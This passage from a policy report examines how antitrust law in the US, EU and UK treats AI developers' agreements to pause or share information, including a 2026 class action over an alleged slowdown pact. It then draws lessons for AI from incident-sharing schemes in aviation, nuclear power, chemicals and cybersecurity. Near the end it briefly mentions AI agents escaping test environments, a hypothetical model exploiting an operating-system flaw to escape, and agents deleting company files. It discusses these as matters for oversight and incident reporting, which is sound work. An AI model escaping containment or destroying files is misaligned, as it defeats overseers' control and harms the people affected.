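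Customers can sue as well. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that a federal judge in California let two subscribers pursue claims of deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. They say Anthropic advertised "5x or 20x more usage" although weekly caps kept them well below that. The judge found the claims plausible enough to continue, but has not found that Anthropic misled anyone.

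Subscribers would find it harder to sue over a broken promise to pause than over a shortfall in usage, which they can measure. They would struggle to show that a safety pledge led them to subscribe or what its breach cost them. A company can also escape liability by openly withdrawing the promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. Deception law therefore works best against a company that secretly ignores a promise while still advertising it. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, or more vaguely.

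### How American antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade in some way, so the Supreme Court reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

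Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company that pauses on its own does not break it, and courts have refused to condemn rivals merely for watching and matching each other. Felstead therefore sees little risk in voluntary pausing but considerable risk in a pausing agreement, because the signatories would be agreeing to limit research, development and supply. Lawyers call this an output restriction, and courts usually treat it as automatically illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court included it among the "paradigmatic" restraints that the Act was meant to prohibit.

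A pause in development could count as a restriction on output even if existing models stay on sale. In an analysis of "pacing agreements", the law firm Holland & Knight points out that such a restriction can concern the quality or pace of production as well as the quantity. The US government challenged an agreement of this kind in 1969, when it sued the American car makers for conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The car makers settled without a trial.

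Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect, largely because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a job. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the claim was true. It held that judges applying the rule of reason ask how a restraint affects competition, and that defendants cannot argue that competition itself is undesirable, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception.

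Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers. Holland & Knight consider it decisive whether a court treats such an agreement as automatically illegal or weighs its effects under the rule of reason. But a developer could still lose under the rule of reason, because the court might refuse to count a lower risk of catastrophe in the agreement's favor. It would do better to argue that the pause helped competition, for instance by producing models that hospitals and banks trusted enough to buy.

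Felstead argues that courts may decline to condemn an output restriction automatically when they have little experience with the type of arrangement, or when the product could not exist unless competitors agreed on some rules, as sports teams must agree on team size. Coordinated pausing is new enough to support the first argument. The second is harder to make, since developers already sell powerful models without any agreement to pause.

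Felstead thinks a mutual auditor that is independent and uses objective tests could help the developers argue for the rule of reason, but he notes that one company's failed test would still suppress another's output. Even if each developer signed a separate contract, a court could still find that they had agreed with each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight and asking them to restrict how other cinemas showed their films. The Supreme Court held that each distributor joined a conspiracy by going along with a plan that it knew depended on the others.

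The same reasoning puts a pledge at legal risk if it takes effect only once rivals join, because that condition shows that each company's restraint depends on the others'. Such a pledge is most effective when every leading developer signs, which is also when it most resembles a cartel. Felstead assesses the two kinds of contract and the statute in the table. The other entries are based on the same test of whether one company's restraint depends on an understanding with another.

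| Form of commitment | Who enforces it | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract between developers | The other signatories | High |
| Separate contracts with an auditor that pauses everyone | The auditor | High, with a better case for the rule of reason |
| Supervisor who can stop only one company | The supervisor | Low if the company signs independently |
| Pledge that waits for rivals | The other signatories | High |
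| One company's deposit | The holder of the money | Low unless rivals agree to post deposits too |
| Statute that requires a pause | Regulators and courts | None for obeying it |
| Liability for deception | The FTC, states and customers | Low, because the promise is the company's own |

The Department of Justice can sue or prosecute companies for antitrust violations, and the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. Even if the federal government approved of a pause and declined to act, the companies might still face lawsuits from states or customers. Private parties who win normally receive three times their losses.

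Courts also will not enforce an agreement that the Sherman Act forbids, so a signatory that wanted to resume training could defend itself by arguing that the pact was illegal. If that argument succeeded, the others could not hold it to the pact, and all the signatories could owe damages for having made it.

### When exchanging information is risky

Competitors may break competition law even without agreeing on a pause. If they tell each other their release dates, prices or training plans, each can compete less hard because it knows the others aren't about to overtake it. A court may also treat the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging information is not automatically illegal, so the legality of an exchange depends heavily on what competitors share and how they share it.

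In 1996, federal agencies adopted a health care policy that set out which information exchanges they considered safe, and advisers in other industries also relied on it. Hospitals could take part in a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter, and it had to be impossible to work out an individual provider's numbers. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, but an exchange with these features is still lower-risk.

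Frontier developers would have trouble meeting those conditions for data about their progress because there are few of them. An average of five companies' capabilities could reveal a good deal to a company that knew its own score and had tested its rivals' products. Delay is a more basic problem. Old data are safer under antitrust law because competitors cannot use them to coordinate, but Fudenberg and Koh's companies need recent data to coordinate. A rule that data must be three months old would add three months to the detection lag.

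Sharing only safety information carries less antitrust risk. A developer can describe how agents escaped from a test environment, or share a better test for biological knowledge, without revealing when its next model will appear. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which provides that exchanging information about cyber threats for security purposes does not violate antitrust law. He thinks some AI safety research might already qualify, but would prefer that Congress say so explicitly.

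Companies have begun with cautious exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though it has published few details. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, but only those already public. Felstead suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of antitrust regulators. That would be a loss, because rivals know least about the models that only a company's own staff can use.

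Publishing information is usually safer than passing it privately to competitors, because customers and regulators benefit too. But a public statement can still create legal risk if it is really an offer to rivals. In 2004 Valassis, an American publisher of coupon inserts for newspapers, used a conference call with investors to set out how it would end a price war with its only competitor. The FTC alleged that this was an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A developer that published "we will halve our training if our two main rivals do" would run a similar risk. It would be safer for the developer to publish a response plan triggered by its own test results or by a regulator's finding.

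A certificate that every developer has stayed below a capability limit would solve the problem of competitors sharing information, but the limit would still be an output restriction if the developers had agreed on it among themselves.

### Guidance and waivers

In 2000 the Department of Justice and the FTC issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how the agencies assessed joint projects and described "safety zones" for those unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who has since become head of the FTC. In March 2026 Felstead proposed that the agencies reinstate them with protection for AI safety research.

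A company can ask the Department of Justice for a "business review", in which the department says how it would apply the law to a specific plan. This could reassure developers about shared tests, but a state or a customer could still sue.

Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protects joint research by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason and by limiting damages against qualifying ventures to the actual loss. It expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes an amendment that would allow such restrictions if they respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. Developers could then pause together after a failed test, but could not make a general agreement to develop more slowly.

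Amodei raised the legal problem when he called for pacing in September 2026. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between companies "or at least" enabled them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that his company did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Business Today reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, considered a waiver unnecessary for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work together on safety.

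Both companies could be right, because they may have had different activities in mind. Existing law probably allows shared tests and incident reports, and a company can invite embedded evaluators in without consulting anyone. But Amodei also suggested that developers might coordinate limits on computing power for training, the nature of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Those limits are much closer to an output restriction, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's confidence extends to them.

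Mediation would give companies less protection than a waiver. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that the officials' approval gave the companies no immunity, because the officials had not followed the procedure Congress had laid down. A White House meeting would therefore not make a pact on training speed legal unless a statute authorised it.

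### The Buist lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. The consumers are asking for triple damages and a court order, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

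The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei showed he understood the legal risk by asking for a waiver, and that OpenAI showed intent by going ahead without one.

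The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as CBS News quotes them. This closely follows the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down, according to Tom's Hardware, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

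The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. *Interstate Circuit* helps them, because it allows a court to infer a conspiracy from an invitation that competitors accept. But a chief executive who praises an essay has not necessarily accepted any limit on training. Altman's clearest promise was to bring in evaluators, which does not restrict any company's output. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers received worse models than they would have without an agreement, and nobody can observe the models the companies would have built.

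The case has so far produced a procedural ruling. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and take the dispute to arbitration, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. The judge refused to separate the company from the case, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it would have been illegal.

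Even if the lawsuit fails, it may discourage other companies from speaking openly. Most of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies' own public statements about coordination, including their doubts about its legality. If companies say less, outsiders will find it harder to tell legitimate safety work from a cartel.

### Who opposes an exemption?

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. Several recommended business reviews. One proposed working through a standard-setting organisation, and another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that developers had shown that their incentives do not protect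 the public.

The specialists disagreed about how far existing law can accommodate safety. Some believed the rule of reason could already distinguish real safety work from a cartel. Another objected that this would require agencies to weigh harm to competition against benefits of a different kind, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids and agencies are not equipped to do. If they did it for AI safety, other industries would ask them to do the same for other social goals.

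Opponents also suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber's specialists said industries have long used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. The leading developers would gain from a pact that also froze their lead over smaller rivals. But someone who distrusts a broad exemption could still accept Felstead's narrower one, which would let companies pause only for a stated danger, for a limited time and under review.

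### Europe and the United Kingdom

An American waiver would not protect developers from the laws of other countries where they sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". Agreements that break this rule are automatically void. Competitors can also break it by privately sharing information about their future plans, even if they agree on nothing further.

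In 2021 the European Commission applied the article to an agreement about technology when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros. They and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. An agreement between AI developers would hold back a danger rather than a safety improvement, but it would also limit technical development.

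European law has a clearer exception, which allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. A pause might promote progress by making models safe enough to use. But a pause agreed by all the leading developers could fail the last condition if it ended competition over capability.

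The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 has a similar prohibition and similar exceptions. The British competition authority's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements allows it to count a climate agreement's benefits to all British consumers, not only to those who buy the product. The same approach to AI would let developers count an agreement's benefits to people who never use their models but would suffer in a disaster.

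### Does the law favour disclosure over agreement?

Competition law is much more permissive of disclosure than of agreements between competitors. A developer may publish its capabilities, its incidents and the triggers for its own pauses. It may also read what its rivals publish and decide independently to slow down when they do. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy requires only that companies watch and match each other in this way, so they could in principle follow it without making an agreement. Getting started is difficult because racing can also be an equilibrium. In Cooper and colleagues' experiments, players in risky games reached the better outcome reliably only when both could send promises, but a court would call an exchange of promises between competitors an agreement.

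A company can bind itself alone, by posting a deposit it would forfeit for breaking its commitment or by submitting to an outside supervisor, but it then bears the burden alone. If racing benefits each company regardless of what its rivals do, companies would need penalties that apply to all of them. If they arrange those penalties privately, they risk antitrust lawsuits, and courts may refuse to enforce the agreement. They can avoid both problems by asking for a statute, and they may ask jointly, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. An antitrust waiver would achieve less than a statute because it would make a contract between developers lawful without requiring any of them to sign it.

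## When has voluntary incident sharing worked in other industries?

Competition law leaves AI developers fairly free to tell each other what has gone wrong, but companies have reasons to keep their accidents to themselves. Aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and cybersecurity have run voluntary schemes for sharing incidents or safety practices, one of them for half a century. The schemes differ in who receives the reports, what protects the reporter, what an organisation loses by staying out and what authority backs them. It is also easier to tell for some schemes than for others whether they prevented harm.

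### How a pilot's report travels

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

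The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It then asked NASA to take over because it recognised that pilots would not trust a programme run by the body that punishes them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and group it with any others about the same event. If they see a hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can correct it. They may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name to the reporter, destroy the original report, and add some of the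 anonymous reports to a public database.

The returned strip proves that the person reported the mistake. If the FAA later discovers it, the FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the person had no violation in the previous five years and sent the report within ten days. The FAA also may not ask NASA who filed a report. A pilot who reports risks very little and gains some protection from punishment, which is valuable only because the FAA does punish violations.

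NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and had received more than 2.3 million by April 2026. It had issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. One alert led Los Angeles airport to repaint and move a marking that pilots might misread in bad weather. But NASA cannot order anyone to correct a hazard, and its staff time is limited. An older InvestigateWest article reported that analysts fully processed only about a fifth of reports, on funding that had not risen since 1997.

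The number of ASRS reports is a poor measure of danger. Reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and rose by 62 per cent over the next three years. NASA regarded the rise as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, but it could equally reflect more flights or more hazards. NASA also does not verify what people report, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

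NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents its Aviation Safety Reporting System has prevented is "unknowable". Better evidence of the system's value is that its reports contributed to specific rules, such as the 1981 ban on unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during take-off and landing.

### Close calls over the Potomac

Many American airlines also run programmes in which pilots report incidents to a committee of company, union and FAA representatives. These reports have similar limits when used as statistics. ACSF (2026), a safety body for business aviation, considers its members' reports good enough to show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

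Airlines also collect recordings from routine flights, which do not depend on anyone being willing to report a mistake. Since 2007 they have pooled this data with pilots' reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, which the non-profit research organisation MITRE runs for the FAA and the industry.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) gave Congress the findings of the accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, which Homendy chairs. Airline pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, about 18 a year. Tracking data showed helicopters and airplanes coming within one nautical mile horizontally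 and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Many of those encounters were probably routine, so the figures do not give a reporting rate. But radar data also showed 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes between 2018 and early 2025.

The pool's analysts had access to some of the tracking data but did not actively monitor it. The Army did not participate in the pool and lacked a robust reporting system of its own. The airline participated but could not see the radar-based measures. Some helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

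Even the FAA, which had the most data, did not recognise the danger. An automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, largely because they were checking for rule violations. Local controllers had unsuccessfully proposed moving the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013. An investigator also told the board that FAA managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*.

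Aviation's protections encourage people to report hazards but don't require anyone to respond to the reports. The board recommended defining close encounters objectively, recording them in a public database, and promptly notifying everyone involved. These measures would at least let outsiders see that a hazard was persisting and ask why nobody had dealt with it.

### Grading nuclear plants in private

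Nuclear operators had also failed to learn from each other. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The plant was running at low power and escaped serious damage. The lesson did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar valve stuck in March 1979 and part of the reactor core melted. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

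INPO analyses significant events and circulates the lessons. It also sends teams to inspect every plant. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that it had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews by 2010. Once a year, INPO's president showed the utilities' chief executives how each company's plants had scored, from the best (1) to the worst (5). One executive called this "management by embarrassment". He thought it worked because nobody at that level wants to look like a poor performer in front of their peers.

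The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) originally sent its detailed plant evaluations to the whole industry. Utility chief executives worried that the reports might hurt their companies, and inspectors began to soften their language. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive later said this led to more candid discussions. Wider disclosure had made the reports less informative, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI incident reports to be both frank and public.

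Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, wrote a stern letter to the owner's chief executive and met him privately, but still found serious problems. It then convened an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the board to retire the company's top managers. Taylor and Wolak present the case as proof that INPO can hold a company to account, but the board was also under pressure from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC had ordered the plant to shut in March 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty, and the company could not restart it without the NRC's approval.

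Insurance also gives utilities a financial reason to support INPO and to care about safety at each other's plants. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. These retrospective premiums, on which the NRC reports to Congress, can exceed 150 million dollars per reactor.

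The nuclear power industry could lose its whole business after another accident, because the public might demand the closure of all nuclear plants and electricity has other sources. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), takes its title from this remark and treats the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

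The plants went from producing less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s to almost 91 per cent in 2010. The risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. Some of that last effect may be chance, since plants tend to improve after unusually bad years anyway.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison. Taylor and Wolak list other possible causes, including tighter federal oversight, research into better inspection methods, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and new pricing rules that rewarded reliable output.

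INPO's members also had little reason to hide anything from each other. Most of them sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so a utility did not lose customers by telling another about a faulty valve. Taylor and Wolak warn that wholesale markets have since given owners a reason to take risks. A 1,000-megawatt plant with running costs of $15 per megawatt-hour earns about $40,000 an hour above those costs when the price is $55. At $3,000, which Texas reached in the summer of 2011, it earns nearly $3 million an hour, so the owner has a strong reason to postpone a shutdown that an inspector recommends.

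### A chemical code without penalties

The American chemical industry set up a weaker scheme after a similar scare. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 per cent ten years earlier. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes with more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt. Members used workshops to exchange advice on accidents and pollution. The codes required them to reduce waste but didn't specify by how much, and each company graded its own progress. When King and Lenox published their evaluation, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000, the association had never expelled a member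 for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of punishment was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish each other.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a government database of the toxic emissions that American factories must report. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

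They gave more weight to chemicals with a lower federal threshold for reporting spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit. A facility that emitted more than this received a worse score, and a firm's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size. They then compared the yearly changes in members' and non-members' scores, allowing for differences such as size, visibility and initial pollution.

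Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, as were larger and better-known firms. Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant in a model that controlled for all fixed differences between firms, but that model could detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it did not speed up their improvement. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the overall trend alone might have made the programme look effective.

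The models explained little of the variation in firms' progress, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others did. Emissions are also only part of safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership reduced accidents. To separate the programme's effect from differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't, the study used variation in regulatory pressure over pollution, which made firms more likely to join but should not have affected accidents directly. A companion paper on 3,278 plants, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found unfavourable results for pollution.

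These results are compatible if companies follow shared advice mainly when they benefit from it themselves. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours. An AI developer would similarly have good reason to act on a rival's warning about agents that delete company files, but less reason to act on a warning about a danger mostly to the public.

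Members benefited from Responsible Care even without cutting pollution faster. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one firm harmed other chemical firms more after the industry's crisis, but less once the programme existed. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) found that members received fewer planned government inspections. Under Mengesha's registry, regulators would reward companies for good response plans by treating them leniently. The chemical industry's experience suggests that officials should wait for evidence of how companies behave before relaxing oversight.

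The programme later acquired more force. From 2005 it required every member to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

### Who investigates if everyone shares?

Companies that suffer cyberattacks can warn others about the attackers' methods. After a presidential directive in 1998, American industries began to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which collect these warnings from their members and pass them on. Banks, electricity companies and hospitals each have one. A company that doesn't join misses the alerts but faces no penalty for not sharing.

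Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled information sharing between firms in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). They found that sharing lets firms reach a given level of security for less money, but also gives each firm a reason to rely on the others' security spending. Without some incentive to contribute, firms invest too little and may withhold what they know.

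An example with invented numbers shows how the temptation to leave investigation to others can cancel the benefit of sharing. Two banks each lose 10 from a new kind of attack unless someone investigates it first, which costs 6. If they share nothing, each spends 6 to investigate and both are safe. If they share everything, one investigation protects both, so each bank hopes the other will pay for it. When neither knows what the other will do, each investigates with a probability of 40 per cent in equilibrium. Waiting then costs a bank 10 × 0.6 = 6 on average, the same as investigating. The banks are no better off than when they shared nothing, and 36 per cent of the time neither investigates and the attack hits both.

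The banks could avoid this by each paying 3 towards a joint team of analysts. Sector centres that charge membership fees do something like this. The fee settles who pays for the analysis, but a bank can still hide its own breaches.

Rivalry can strengthen the case for sharing. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose found that sharing was worth more to firms whose products were closer substitutes. In their model, better security raises demand, and sharing also softens price competition, which benefits the firms at their customers' expense.

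Fear of lawsuits also discouraged companies from sharing. Felstead wants to extend the antitrust protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to AI safety. The act also shields companies from liability when they share threat information according to its rules. It exempts what they send to the government from public records requests and restricts regulators from using it against them. The act does not require anyone to share.

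The protection has become unreliable. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November for less than three months. In early 2026 Congress extended it again, but only to 30 September of that year. Companies are unlikely to build a long-term programme or rewrite their contracts around immunity that could lapse again if Congress misses the next deadline.

There is little evidence about results, because the information-sharing centres can count the warnings they send but not the attacks those warnings prevent. In 2024, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of cyber threat indicators shared through the government's automated channel fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Companies had legal protection when they shared information, but no strong reason to share it.

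### How voluntary were the successes?

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Chemicals before 2005 | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, company committees and a shared data pool | INPO | The trade association | Sector centres and the government |
| What protects the reporter | Anonymity and a waiver of penalties | Confidential plant evaluations | Companies graded themselves | Legal immunity while the 2015 Act is in force |
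| What a non-participant loses | The waiver, or access to pooled data | Insurance and standing with peers | Membership of the association | Other members' alerts |
| Authority behind the scheme | The FAA, which can suspend licences | The NRC, which can shut plants | Expulsion, which the association never used | No power to compel sharing under the Act |
| Evidence of results | Many specific corrections, but no count of accidents prevented | Large improvement with several possible causes | No faster fall in emissions, but fewer accidents | Mostly counts of warnings |

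Aviation and nuclear power have the most convincing records. People in both industries chose to report, but they did so knowing that a regulator could impose serious penalties. Although no law requires a pilot to report an incident to NASA, she has more reason to do so because the FAA might otherwise suspend her licence. A utility could in theory have left INPO, but it would have lost its insurance and had to deal with the NRC alone.

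King and Lenox reach a similar conclusion by comparing Responsible Care with INPO. They note that INPO had fewer members, that regulation reduced competition between them, and that the NRC could punish members that took advantage of the others. INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders", people who can see what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

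Four industries are too few to prove that penalties made incident sharing work. The utilities in INPO also had regulated prices and a common fear of closure, either of which might have been enough to make them cooperate. The cases do show that immunity achieves little when companies face no penalties. An AI law that protected developers from punishment for reporting an incident would give them little reason to report it if they faced no punishment for concealing it.

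### Would it work for AI developers?

Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so each can more easily notice who is contributing. Their chief executives could meet in one room, as the utilities' did. But anonymity would be much harder to preserve. NASA receives some 10,000 reports a month, which helps keep a pilot anonymous, but rivals could probably identify an AI developer from any detailed account of a failed training run. An incident-sharing scheme for AI would have to rely on confidentiality or legal protection instead.

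NASA's system also lets pilots bypass their employer and report hazards that the airline would rather ignore. Most proposals for AI incident reporting don't let employees do this. An equivalent for AI would let engineers report to a neutral body and protect them against dismissal and claims that they had revealed trade secrets. Their managers might still work out who wrote a report, because few people know the details of any one incident.

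Logs of what AI models do in training and testing could serve the same purpose as flight recorders, provided someone had a duty to read them. An embedded evaluator could count every attempt by a model to leave its test environment, including those that staff considered too trivial to report. For the counts to be comparable, developers would first have to agree on what qualifies as an attempt. Aviation still lacked this kind of definition for close encounters between aircraft in 2025.

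Developers share a reputation to some extent. A disaster at one could bring restrictions on all, so each has an interest in its rivals' safety. But customers can tell the leading models apart more easily than they could tell chemical firms apart, so a developer might win business from a rival that had a minor accident. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks have no equivalent of INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, partly because the economy cannot do without banks, so each bank expects the industry to survive a scandal. AI developers may expect the same if governments regard their products as essential to competing with China, and so may have less reason to care about their rivals' safety.

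A law could create the missing common interest with something like the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums. Suppose five developers had to split the cost of any AI accident equally, and one accident would cost 10 billion dollars. A developer whose warning reduced a rival's chance of an accident by one percentage point would save 20 million dollars on average, whereas without the law it might save nothing. But each developer would pay only a fifth of the cost of its own accidents, which would weaken its incentive to prevent them. Nuclear operators still have a strong reason to be careful because an accident can destroy a plant worth billions, but an AI developer whose model harmed strangers might keep its computers and customers.

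AI differs most from aviation in that incident information can be competitively valuable. Airlines do not gain passengers by knowing about a confusing chart that others have missed. In AI, the explanation of a failure may include the training method that caused it, and that method may also be what makes the model good. Sharing the explanation would then give competitors part of the developer's advantage.

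Incident reports can also reveal a developer's capabilities. If an unreleased model discovered an unknown flaw in an operating system and used it to escape from a test environment, a report would help other developers secure their own tests. But it would also show them how far ahead the company was, and the models of AI races make conflicting predictions about whether that would make rivals more or less careful.

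A neutral body could reduce the leak by passing on only what others need to protect themselves, as NASA does in its alerts. It could name the safeguard that failed and describe how to test for the same weakness, without saying which model was involved or how well it performed on other tasks. Developers would still learn that someone had built a model capable of the escape. A company could hide that too by delaying its report until it launched the model, but others might meet the same failure in the meantime, as happened within six weeks in the TWA case.

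## What changed where incident reporting became compulsory?

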